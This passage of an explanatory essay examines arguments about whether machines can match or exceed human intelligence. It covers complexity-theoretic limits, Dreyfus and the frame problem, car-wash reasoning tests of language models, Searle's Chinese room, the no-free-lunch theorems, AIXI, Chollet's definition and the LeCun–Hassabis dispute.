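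Even if repaired, the theorem would limit only how well machines can imitate people. Its standard for success is that a person might have behaved the same way, so a brilliant chess move that no person would consider is a failure. A program that learns by playing against itself doesn't sample human behaviour, so the theorem wouldn't limit how good it can become.

### Hard in the worst case

A worst-case result is about the hardest instances of a problem. The Ingenia theorem averages over situations but takes the worst case over sources of data, so it includes the strange sources. Guerzhoy compares it to satisfiability, a problem in which a program gets a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" and has to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every list. But if each condition mentions only two letters, the problem is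 easy. "A or B" means that if A is false then B must be true, and the program can follow the chain of consequences. A particular list isn't necessarily hard just because satisfiability is hard in general.

*10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, goes further and claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or of people, because its theorems mainly describe how fully general, deterministic solutions behave as problems grow without limit. This claim is too strong, since the Ingenia theorem also covers methods that use chance and do only slightly better than guessing. Banks also rely on the belief that some problems are too hard for a thief's computer to solve. But cryptographers choose problems that seem hard in nearly every instance, because a code that is hard to break only in the worst case would be useless.

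The post is right that an intractability theorem describes what happens as *n* increases forever and doesn't establish the size at which a problem becomes impractical to solve. A method could fail on astronomically complex situations and still handle every situation a person will meet in a lifetime.

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. For 60 cities there are nearly 10⁸⁰ routes, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every map, but some very large maps can still be solved. In 2006 researchers used methods that rule out enormous numbers of routes at once to find the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and prove that no other was shorter. People can sketch a decent route through a few dozen cities by eye, but they cannot come close to solving a problem of this size.

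### Is it inherently hard to find proofs?

Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, argue that settling open mathematical questions is hard for any computational system, and that AI will not change this. They treat the task as a single problem with infinitely many instances, each of which is to decide whether a given statement follows from some accepted axioms.

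A simple procedure can always determine whether a number is prime. For example, 667,071 is not prime, because 3 divides it, while 666,889 is. Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can always determine whether a mathematical statement has a proof. A computer can check all possible proofs in order of length, and if the statement is a theorem, it will eventually find a proof. If the statement isn't a theorem, the search may never stop, and there is no general way to tell such a search from one that needs more time.

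A search for a proof of a mathematical statement must eventually stop if the proof is limited to, say, a million symbols, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with the limit. In a 1956 letter, Gödel asked von Neumann how quickly the best method could determine whether such a proof exists. He thought machines could entirely replace a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions if the time needed grew only in proportion to the proof's length or its square. His question is closely related to whether P equals NP, and it is still open.

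Dean and Naibo describe three successes of automated mathematics as refined brute force and find them less threatening than they look. In the 1990s, a theorem-proving program settled an old question in algebra. In 2016, a satisfiability program showed that however one divides the numbers from 1 to 7,825 into two groups, at least one group contains a triple with a² + b² = c². In 2024, a language model, combined with other methods, improved a known result about large sets of points with no three in a line. The statements also have a simple logical form, so a finite object that a computer can check is enough to establish each result.

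That description fits their examples well but is harder to apply to some later work, such as the proof about the equations of fluid flow that Genewein and colleagues list. But the general argument doesn't depend on the examples. Any given method will leave some statements unsettled, and a superintelligence will have open problems too.

Dean and Naibo think open questions will remain difficult for computers for essentially the reason they are difficult for humans. They add that the task is harder still if, as Lucas thinks, mathematicians are after truth and not just what follows from a list of axioms, because deciding which statements of arithmetic are true is much further beyond any algorithm than deciding which are provable. The mathematician G. H. Hardy was glad in 1929 that no mechanical rules could settle every question, since with such rules "our activities as mathematicians would come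 to an end". Machines could overtake every living mathematician without such rules, just as one mathematician can be much better than another without them.

### Limits that bind people too

Cognitive scientists generally assume that people's abilities are subject to the same limits. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* calls this the Tractable Cognition thesis, which van Rooij helped to formulate. People must do all their thinking with finite brains and in finite time, so an account of thinking can't be right if it requires more steps than a person could perform in the age of the universe.

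People don't solve intractable problems in general either. They solve some cases, find rough answers to others and fail at the rest. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that humanlike thought requires solving the frame problem, which is to work out what an action changes without checking every fact about the world. The general problem is intractable, but as Guerzhoy observes, nobody claims that people always solve it exactly, so a machine needn't do so to match them.

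To show that machines cannot exceed human intelligence, a theorem would have to identify something that people can do and machines cannot. Lucas and Penrose tried to do that, but their argument failed because it required people to know their own consistency. The complexity results don't distinguish between people and machines. Brcic and Yampolskiy collected dozens of impossibility theorems that they consider important for AI, including limits on predicting, explaining and controlling advanced machines. None of these theorems rules out building such machines, and Brcic and Yampolskiy assume from the start that intelligent behaviour is computable.

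Chess on boards of any size is intractable, and the proof doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that the time needed to work out perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board, so no person or machine will ever play perfectly on every board. Neither can yet play perfectly on the ordinary board of 64 squares, but machines still beat people on it.

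## Does human thought rest on something no program can have?

The arguments of Lucas, Penrose and van Rooij depend on theorems. Other critics start from ordinary activities, such as crossing a busy street or joining a conversation, in which people act sensibly without following any rule they could state. If people can do this only because they have living bodies and care how things turn out, a program may be unable to. Some philosophers object instead that even a program that did everything a person does would not be thinking.

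### Skill without rules

Hubert Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT in the mid-1960s, when the laboratory there was trying to write intelligence down as facts and rules. He predicted that this would fail, and explained why in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and its 1992 edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*. He drew on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who observed that a person using a hammer simply hammers, without thinking of it as an object with a list of properties. The skill involves a body, a workshop full of other equipment, and purposes such as building a house. Dreyfus took the book's epigraph from Blaise Pascal, who wrote that the mind handles such matters "tacitly, naturally, and without technical rules".

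Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, applied this to common sense in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988). Researchers had assumed that common sense is a large stock of knowledge, but the brothers thought it might be know-how, meaning a grasp of what to do in a vast number of particular cases. A child who plays with water, sand and blocks for several years learns how each typically behaves. When researchers tried to write out this everyday physics, they got either rules that required further common sense to understand or formulas too complicated to be in any child's head.

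Marvin Minsky proposed in 1973 to store everyday knowledge in "frames", outlines of typical situations, such as a child's birthday party, with default answers filled in. A birthday frame would include a cake by default. But a program would still have to determine when the frame applied and when to drop a default. Terry Winograd, who wrote one of the most famous programs of the period, concluded that nobody knew how to formalise the background that settles such questions, and he began teaching Heidegger in his computer science course at Stanford.

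### Telling what matters

Suppose someone wants to wash her car at a car wash 50 metres from her home. She has to drive rather than walk, because the car needs to be there. Countless other facts are true of her situation, including the colour of the car, the price of petrol and the health benefits of walking, but she doesn't reject them one at a time. The problem of relevance is to explain how anyone finds the fact that matters without checking all the others.

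AI researchers first met a narrower version, the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) recounts how philosophers widened it. Daniel Dennett told a story about a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. It proves that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and the bomb goes off as it starts another proof about how often the wheels will turn. They tell a third robot to ignore irrelevant consequences, but it stays outside the room, identifying thousands of them to ignore.

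Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, use the third robot's predicament, in effect, to argue that living things are not computers. They contrast the "large world" of organisms, where problems are vague and almost anything might matter, with the "small world" of a program, where someone has already fixed what can count as a fact, a move or a goal. Simplified, the argument runs:

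1. Before an agent can apply any rule or rule of thumb, it has to pick out which features of its situation matter.
2. Nobody can list all the features that might matter, and those that matter in different situations share no property that a formula could mention.
3. If the agent finds them by searching, it first has to know where to search, which is the same problem again, and so on without end.
4. So no algorithm can completely capture how an agent picks out what matters.
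5. Organisms do pick out what matters, so at bottom they are not computing.

Jaeger and colleagues credit even bacteria with this ability, because a bacterium swims towards sugar and away from poison. They explain it by the way organisms build and maintain themselves. An organism can die, so things can be good or bad for it. They think a system must want something for anything to be relevant to it.

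The third step is the weakest, because the regress begins only if every choice requires an earlier choice, and a reflex requires none. Bacteria such as *E. coli* in effect compare the amount of sugar now with the amount a few seconds ago, and turn less often if it is rising. A program of a few lines can follow the same rule. Jaeger and colleagues themselves say that bacteria acquired such habits by trial and error over many generations. Training might likewise give a network responses that need no search.

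They can answer that the bacterium's goal is its own, while a programmer gave the program its goal. That difference in where goals come from is real, but they would need a further argument to show that a system given its goal by someone else must be worse at finding what matters. They also accept that algorithms can mimic the process, though never capture it "in its entirety", and they don't say how good the mimicry can get. *Closing the Loop* (2024) adds that they consider only Turing machines and ignore less conventional kinds of computation.

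### Machines that learn their skills

Dreyfus's complaint about rules applies to the programs he was criticising and much less to neural networks. Dreyfus and Dreyfus recognised this in 1988, writing that networks might even prove Heidegger right by showing that a system can behave intelligently without a theory of its world. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) makes a similar point about Cook Ding, a butcher in an ancient Chinese story who cuts up oxen with effortless skill. No list of if-then rules could cover every angle of his wrist, but robots can now learn some delicate movements by imitation and by trial and error.

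Networks also have a way of weighing relevance that Dreyfus's opponents lacked. Most language models use a method called attention, in which the network turns each word into lists of numbers. To set how much one word draws on another, it multiplies two of these lists entry by entry and adds the products. If the totals for two earlier words are 2 and 0, a standard formula gives them weights of e²/(e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.88 and 0.12. Training adjusts the numbers that produce the lists, so nobody writes a rule about which words matter. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) grants that this escapes Dreyfus's criticism of rules, but objects that the network calculates relevance without caring about anything.

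More than one rule always fits the examples a network has seen, but people share a sense of which rule is natural. Most would continue 2, 4, 8 with 16, although 14 also fits if the gaps grow by two each time. Dreyfus and Dreyfus also suspected that a network would share such judgements only if it shared people's needs, emotions and vulnerable bodies. Language models have none of these, but they learn from an enormous amount of writing by people who had them. Researchers can test how much of human judgement a network can pick up this way.

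Landgrebe and Smith say that practical intelligence, the unconscious know-how behind everyday behaviour, leaves no data for learning systems to train on. They also consider it the foundation of intellectual ability. If both claims are right, a system that learned mainly from text should be bad at intellectual work. But language models can write working programs and solve hard problems in mathematics. So either much intellectual work doesn't need practical intelligence, or text contains some of it.

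Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, supports the second possibility. She argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in a sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies: the system contains rules that it never states but that affect what it does. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), Davies himself denied that neural networks have such knowledge, and the sociologist Harry Collins holds that deep learning doesn't acquire the social understanding on which intelligence depends. Budding's conclusion is about structure inside the network, so it leaves open whether a machine could calm a frightened child. Bodily skill is even harder to judge from text, and *Transforming Agency* (2024) considered it too early to say whether robots that use these models would succeed.

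### The car wash, tested

The car wash question became a popular test of language models in early 2026 because many of them got it wrong. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question twenty times under each of several conditions. With no other instructions, the model never gave the right answer, which is to drive. Giving it facts about the user, including where the car was parked, raised its score to 30 percent. Telling it to set out the situation and the task before answering raised the score to 85 percent.

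*The Model Says Walk* (2026) reports a more revealing experiment on seven models, which varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the results with questions about walking or driving to a coffee shop. Driving to the car wash is right at any distance, so distance should have made no difference, but it did for every model. At 100 metres, six of the seven favoured walking, each by odds of about nine to one or more. Mentioning the car wash pushed the models towards driving by a roughly constant amount, so they treated the need for the car as one factor to weigh against distance, when it should have settled the question.

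Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built 1,145 questions of this kind. Each asks for help with a plan that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes, and includes numbers that invite calculation. A model passes if it spots the problem and declines to go along with the plan. Of the twelve models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 54.8 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5 percent and the weakest model 8.8 percent. The models failed more often when a question contained more numbers.

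These scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected questions that a strong model had already got wrong. People also fall for trick questions. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many say two, even though they know the ark was Noah's.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to apply it. In some cases, a model noticed the problem and went along with the plan anyway. When the researchers asked four models about the same facts without the misleading task, the models corrected more than 90 percent of these answers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models had already shown in these cases that they knew the facts. The researchers did not repeat the test on the cases in which a model noticed nothing, which made up 31 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's answers.

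The results support Dreyfus on one point, since a system can know a great deal and still miss what matters. *ProRAC* (2025) similarly found that language models sometimes lose track of what an action changes or overlook its indirect effects. But these failures don't seem to reflect a fixed barrier. Stronger models generally did better, and Jo's most helpful instruction did not mention that the car had to be there, so the model found that fact itself once it had stated the task. The improvement is fragile, though. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials with this instruction alone, but in no more than 30 percent of trials when the instruction was part of a longer prompt.

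### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined himself alone in a room, receiving slips of paper with Chinese writing on them. He knows no Chinese, but he has an English rulebook that tells him which shapes to send back in response to which shapes. The rules are so good that people outside think they are corresponding with a native speaker, but Searle still doesn't understand a word. A computer does only what he does, so he concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, however well the machine performs. In his terms, a program has syntax, which is rules about shapes, but no semantics, which is meaning.

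Critics have made four main replies:

- **The whole system understands.** Searle is only one part of it, as a single neuron is only one part of a brain. He answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and then he would be the whole system and still know no Chinese. His critics say that his head would then contain a second system that does understand, much as one computer can run two programs.
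- **A robot would understand.** Cameras and arms would connect the symbols to the things they stand for. Searle replied that the camera's signals would reach him as more symbols.
- **A simulated brain would understand.** The program could copy every nerve signal in a Chinese speaker's head. Searle imagined doing this with water pipes and valves, and thought that neither he nor the pipes would understand anything.
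- **People have no better evidence about one another.** They judge by behaviour that other people understand, so they should judge machines the same way. Searle said that the question was what understanding is, and not how people detect it.

The thought experiment relies on the intuition that nothing in the room understands, but that intuition is hard to trust because nobody has reliable intuitions about a process this large. A language model with a hundred billion adjustable numbers does about two hundred billion multiplications and additions for each word or piece of a word it produces. At one a second, a man would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single one by hand.

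Searle also pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. But a computer that simulates adding does add. Much of the dispute is about whether thinking is more like rain or more like arithmetic. Searle regarded the brain as a machine, so he accepted that some machines can think. He thought brains have causal powers that a program lacks, but he couldn't say what they are.

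### Is a good enough performance intelligence?

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in the journal *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. They define it as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, across many subjects and with depth in each. Erika Johnson, writing for their university, describes the levels of evidence they use. The lowest is ordinary conversation, where people in a 2025 experiment judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73 percent of the time. The next is expert work, such as gold-medal performance in olympiads. The four think the best models have reached both levels. They don't require the highest level, revolutionary discoveries, because few people make any.

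Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their main argument about method, which is that nobody looks inside other people's heads to check that they understand, so it would be unfair to demand this of machines. They also deny that intelligence needs a body, citing Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Daily Nous readers objected that Hawking did have a body, and that motor control seems to be among the human abilities the definition covers.

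The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a more basic objection in the same discussion. In principle, a huge table that listed a good reply to every possible message would pass any typed test, though nobody would call the table intelligent. No real machine works this way, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ possible strings of 20 words, about as many as the atoms in the observable universe. But Maudlin's point is that if a table could produce the behaviour even in principle, intelligence can't simply be the behaviour. He adds that language models show an unintelligent system needn't be that large, but the two sides disagree about whether language models are unintelligent.

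In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) replied that the *Nature* article's definition of intelligence includes mere simulations, just as defining gold as "a yellow metal" would include fool's gold. He thinks intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. He compares AI to stage magic, which the audience knows isn't real magic, however good the show, because it is done by sleight of hand. In his view, programs respond only to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, so better performance only makes the simulation more convincing.

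Feser is right that the definition doesn't distinguish intelligence from a perfect imitation. Chen and his co-authors regard intelligence as a matter of what a system can do, so they would see no difference between the two. The comparison with magic assumes that ordinary mechanisms can't produce real intelligence. But neurons also respond to physical signals and not to meanings, so Feser's argument seems to apply to brains too. He can accept this, because he believes that the human intellect is not material. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call it a mistake to think that something as profound as intelligence must have profound parts.

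Even if Searle and Feser are right, their objection doesn't limit what machines can do. Searle assumes that his room gives perfect answers. On this view, a machine could find proofs and cures that no person could find and still not be thinking. It would still count as a superintelligence under the usual definitions, which concern only performance. A critic who expects the lack of understanding to cause mistakes can say which ones, and researchers can then look for them, as they did with the car wash. Feser says that programs do make mistakes about nuances of meaning, but he allows that more data might fix this, and he doesn't name any task that a program could never do.

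## Is there such a thing as general intelligence, and can it be defined?

A definition of intelligence by performance must specify which tasks count. The usual answer is nearly all cognitive tasks for a superintelligence and most of them for an AGI. Both answers assume that one system can be good at many unrelated tasks, which a well-known theorem appears to rule out.

### No free lunch

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved that all search methods do equally well on average over all possible problems. A search method looks for the best of many options, such as the highest point on a map, by checking one option at a time. Averaged over every conceivable landscape, a method that climbs towards higher ground finds peaks no sooner than one that heads downhill or one that checks points at random. Wolpert had published a similar theorem about learning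 from examples a year earlier.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the learning version with an example about breakfast. Someone eats porridge on three mornings and guesses before each meal whether it will be tasty. With two possible outcomes a day, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 histories. The table shows how many correct guesses two methods make, both of which guess "yes" on the first day.

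| Was it tasty? | Guess the same as yesterday | Guess the opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 3 | 1 |
| yes, yes, no | 2 | 2 |
| yes, no, yes | 1 | 3 |
| yes, no, no | 2 | 2 |
| no, yes, yes | 1 | 1 |
| no, yes, no | 0 | 2 |
| no, no, yes | 1 | 1 |
| no, no, no | 2 | 0 |

Each column adds up to 12 correct guesses out of 24, or 50 percent. All 128 possible methods for this problem score 50 percent. Each method gets all three guesses right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in three, and none right in one.

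This is because, whatever has happened so far, the next bowl is tasty in exactly half of the remaining histories. If all eight histories are equally likely, the past carries no information about the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore say that giving every history the same weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years. Someone who gave equal weight to every possible sequence of colours would think the sky as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

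### A world with patterns

Suppose instead that the cook is fairly consistent. Three times out of four, all three bowls are alike, and they are equally likely to be all good or all bad. The rest of the time, the six mixed histories are equally likely. Guessing the same as yesterday is now right 72 percent of the time, and guessing the opposite is right 28 percent of the time.

So in a world with regularities, some methods work well and others work badly. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, emphasizes the ones that work badly. He treats all problems as equally likely only as a mathematical tool, not as a claim about the world. But he also says that pointing to regularities in the world does not justify any particular method, because the method has to suit those regularities. One of his examples is cross-validation, in which a researcher holds back some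 data, tests several learning methods on it and keeps the one that does best. A perverse researcher could keep the one that does worst, and over all possible problems this would beat cross-validation as often as it lost to it. Although no one would choose a method this way, Wolpert says nobody has formally stated the assumption about the world that makes it a bad idea.

Experiments can partly settle whether existing learning methods suit real data. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) approached the question using Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints some data. A very short program can print a million ones in a row, but printing the results of a million coin tosses usually takes a program about a million binary digits long. Nearly all possible data resemble the coin tosses, since at most one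 string in about 500,000 can be shortened by 20 binary digits or more. An average over all possible data is therefore almost entirely an average over noise.

Goldblum and colleagues found that trained neural networks can greatly compress the labels in real data sets. They then took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, arranged the entries like pixels in a picture, and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks learned from the tables even though a table of flights has no edges or shapes, and the researchers could prove that much of what the networks learned would carry over to new cases. Language models with random settings favoured simple sequences of numbers over complicated ones before any training.

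This is good evidence that one learner can suit many kinds of problem, though researchers tend to collect data where they expect to find a pattern. Wolpert could also reply that the evidence covers only past data, but Hume's problem applies to people as much as to machines. Over all possible problems, a human brain would average 50 percent in the porridge game, like every other method. The theorem rules out a learner that is best at everything, but it gives no reason to think that people are as close to that ideal as possible.

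### Universal intelligence

A definition of general intelligence can get around the theorem by giving some problems more weight than others. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed weights that favour simplicity. Every program that could have produced the data counts as a hypothesis, and a program ℓ binary digits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ). Suppose the data are 2, 4, 8, the program for "keep doubling" is 20 digits long, and the program for "let the gaps grow by two" is 23. Doubling then has 2³ = 8 times the weight, so under these weights the next number is much more likely to be 16 than 14.

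Preferring short programs can look like a matter of taste, but it comes with a guarantee. In the simplest case, a predictor has to guess a sequence of yeses and noes that some program produces:

1. The weights of all the programs add up to at most 1. (This requires a way of writing programs in which none is the beginning of another.)
2. The predictor gives whichever answer has more weight behind it. If the answer is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight was on programs that have now failed, and the predictor discards them.
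3. After m mistakes, therefore, at most 2^(−m) of the weight is left.
4. The true program never fails. If it is K digits long, its weight of 2^(−K) is always part of what is left, so m can't be greater than K.

If a 1,000-digit program can generate a sequence, the predictor will make at most 1,000 mistakes on it, even if the sequence goes on forever. Lattimore and Hutter caution that the bound can't be used to predict when the mistakes will come. They also show how a preference for simplicity can fail when a learner gets all its examples at once. Suppose the sixteen strings from 0000 to 1111 are each labeled with their first digit, and a learner is shown the labels of only the first eight, which are all 0. The simplest rule is that every label is 0, but this is wrong for the other eight strings. Choosing the examples at random would very probably have prevented the error.

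In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter extended the idea from predicting to acting. They defined the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- μ is an environment, meaning a world together with a task in it. The sum, Σ, runs over every environment that a computer program could produce.
- K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for that environment, so simpler environments get more weight.
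- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 and therefore weights of ½, ¼ and ⅛. A specialist that earns 0.9 in the simplest one and nothing in the others scores 0.45. A generalist that earns 0.6 in all three scores 0.525. The generalist's breadth gives it the higher score, but the weights determine the size of its advantage.

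Hutter had earlier described AIXI, the agent that gets the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as one it might be in, starts from Solomonoff's weights and revises them as observations come in. At each step it chooses the action with the greatest expected total future reward. It explores without being told to whenever what it would learn is likely to bring more reward later.

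### What the theory proves

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, treat AIXI as the theoretical limit of machine intelligence. The central result is that no agent can expect more reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments with these weights. This follows from AIXI's definition, since it maximises the quantity that the score measures. AIXI can still do badly in some environments. If an agent must choose between two doors, one of which permanently ends all reward, and nothing indicates which, AIXI may choose that door as easily as any other agent.

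Genewein and colleagues point out that, unlike much of machine learning theory, the theory does not assume that the environment is ergodic or that its rules stay the same. The rules can change in any way that a program could produce. This bears on Landgrebe and Smith's argument that machines cannot cope with the human world because it is non-ergodic. If that world is computable, AIXI would cope with it as well as any agent could, so being non-ergodic can't put it beyond every possible learner. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that AIXI is not a machine, because nobody could ever run it.

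The theory also defines "above the human level" exactly, as a higher score than people get on a continuous scale. People score somewhere below the top of that scale, but the theory leaves open how far below they are and whether the gap matters for anything people care about.

### Where the theory falls short

AIXI is not computable. Finding the shortest program for some data would require trying all the shorter ones, and Turing's halting problem means no general method can tell which of them will ever finish. Programmers have written approximations that improve with more computation, but the simplest need rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains. Genewein and colleagues concede that recent progress has not come mainly from the theory, but they see a connection, because a network that learns to predict text under the logarithmic score is in effect learning to compress it, as Solomonoff's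 method does. They think this gives some support to the idea that present methods could lead to much further progress, though they call the arguments incomplete and inconclusive.

The score also depends on the language used to write the programs. A program of fixed length can translate any general-purpose language into any other, but a translator 100 digits long can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Theorists often treat the choice of language as harmless because the translator's length stops mattering with enough data. However, Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, a short survey of the field, points out that the right choice can make any agent optimal on Legg and Hutter's measure. For example, an agent that only ever presses the left-hand button would score very highly in a language with very short programs for worlds that reward pressing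 left and long ones for everything else. Nobody would choose that language, but the formula doesn't rule it out. The choice of language is thus a form of the bias that every learner needs under the no free lunch theorem.

Finally, the theory treats AIXI as separate from the world it acts on. AIXI is not computable but considers only computable hypotheses, so none of them can contain AIXI itself or another agent like it. A real machine runs on hardware that its own actions might damage or improve, and it may face rivals as clever as itself. Genewein and colleagues report that Meulemans and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with a version of the theory in which agents reason about worlds that include other such agents.

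### Skill or the speed of learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed a different definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He held that a system's skill is a poor measure of its intelligence, because its designers can raise its skill by building in knowledge or giving it enormous amounts of practice. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, the amount of experience it had and how different the new tasks are from that experience. If two people end up equally good at a card game, one after ten rounds and the other after a thousand, the quicker learner has shown more intelligence. A chess program that engineers wrote entirely by hand may beat every human player without showing any intelligence in this sense. Chollet also made a test called ARC, in which the solver sees a few pairs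 of coloured grids in each puzzle and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other.

Chollet's measure of intelligence is closer to Legg and Hutter's than it appears. Bennett calls it a descendant of theirs because both rely on Kolmogorov complexity, and he criticises both for treating intelligence as a property of software, separate from the body and surroundings it works through. Legg and Hutter's score also penalises slow learning, because it counts the reward an agent collects while it is still learning. The main difference is that an agent with the right answers built in gets full credit on Legg and Hutter's measure but a lower score on Chollet's.

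Which definition is more useful depends on what someone wants to know. A bank that fears a machine will break into its computers needs to know what the machine can do, however it acquired the skill, while an employer who wants to give a machine jobs that nobody can foresee needs to know how fast it learns. Landgrebe and Smith's definition, which requires adequate responses without preparation, is closer to Chollet's. It is also harder to meet by relying on stored examples, which is one reason they and the enthusiasts reach different conclusions about the same machines.

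### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 two of the best-known people in the field argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that it does not. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is "simply an illusion". He said people are terrible at chess, for example, because they can't hold enough lines of play in memory.

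Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, as the no free lunch theorem implies. But he argued that brains are extremely general because, like a Turing machine, their architecture could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

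Each of them makes a true point that proves little. A person with unlimited time and paper could carry out any program by hand, but so could a cheap pocket computer with unlimited storage, and nobody calls that intelligent. Carrying out a procedure is also much easier than finding the right one. LeCun's claim about specialisation applies to machines as well as brains. Consider rules that give a yes or no answer for every combination of 100 yes-or-no features. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations, so writing down an arbitrary rule takes about 10³⁰ binary digits. A brain with 10¹⁵ synapses can hold only a tiny fraction of such rules. No machine that people could build would do noticeably better, but almost all of the missing rules are noise that nobody would want to learn.

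The disagreement is about tasks that have patterns to learn but are unlike anything people evolved to do. Mathematics and aircraft design suggest that people can learn many such tasks, although chess suggests that they may still do some of them badly.

### A case for specialists

Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors set out his position at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that people can't see their own blind spots and so mistake the range of human abilities for the full range possible. Walking feels easy and chess feels hard because evolution prepared people for walking. In their view, even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

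They then group existing definitions of AGI by their flaws. Some demand success at everything computable, which no system with finite resources could achieve. Others use people as the standard, but they argue that human intelligence isn't general. OpenAI's definition, outperforming people at most economically valuable work, would require an ever-growing list of tests. They want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed people at anything people do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns.

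LeCun denies that intelligence is general, but he does not deny that machines can surpass people. His chess example is evidence that human ability can be well below what is possible. A system that could outdo people at any human task after some training would come very close to what most writers call superintelligence, and for many practical purposes it would be superintelligent. However, he thinks that language models alone won't lead to human-level machines and that people who expect AGI within a year or two are deluded.

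Goldfeder and colleagues' argument for specialised AI is weaker than their argument about people. They say that a system which spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each, and that an AI which folds proteins should not also fold laundry. This assumes that tasks compete for energy, but one skill can serve many tasks. Someone who learns to read can use the skill in medicine, law and cookery without learning it again for each. The researchers accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share some structure, and can hurt when they conflict. The no free lunch theorem doesn't settle which will happen, because it averages over all possible tasks, including random ones that nobody needs a machine to do well. The researchers also observe that many large models send each input to a specialised part of the network, which suggests that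 one system can contain many specialists.

Their proposal also doesn't avoid the problem of weights. They include tasks outside the human range only if the tasks are useful, and they leave it to others to define usefulness.

### What test scores have in common

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even in areas as different as classics and telling musical notes apart. One might not expect this if human intelligence were only a bundle of separate skills. Spearman attributed the pattern to a general factor, which psychologists call *g*. In 1993 John Carroll reanalysed more than 400 sets of test results and found such a factor again.

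Psychologists measure how closely two tests are related by their correlation, which is 0 if the scores are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion. With ten tests and a correlation of 0.4 between every pair, a single factor accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.4) / 10, or 46 percent, of the differences in people's scores.

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that many independent abilities could produce the same pattern of correlations between test scores, so the correlations need not come from a single thing in the brain. Suppose the mind has 100 unrelated elements and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Two tests then share about 36 elements, and their scores will correlate at about 36/60 = 0.6, even though the model includes no general ability.

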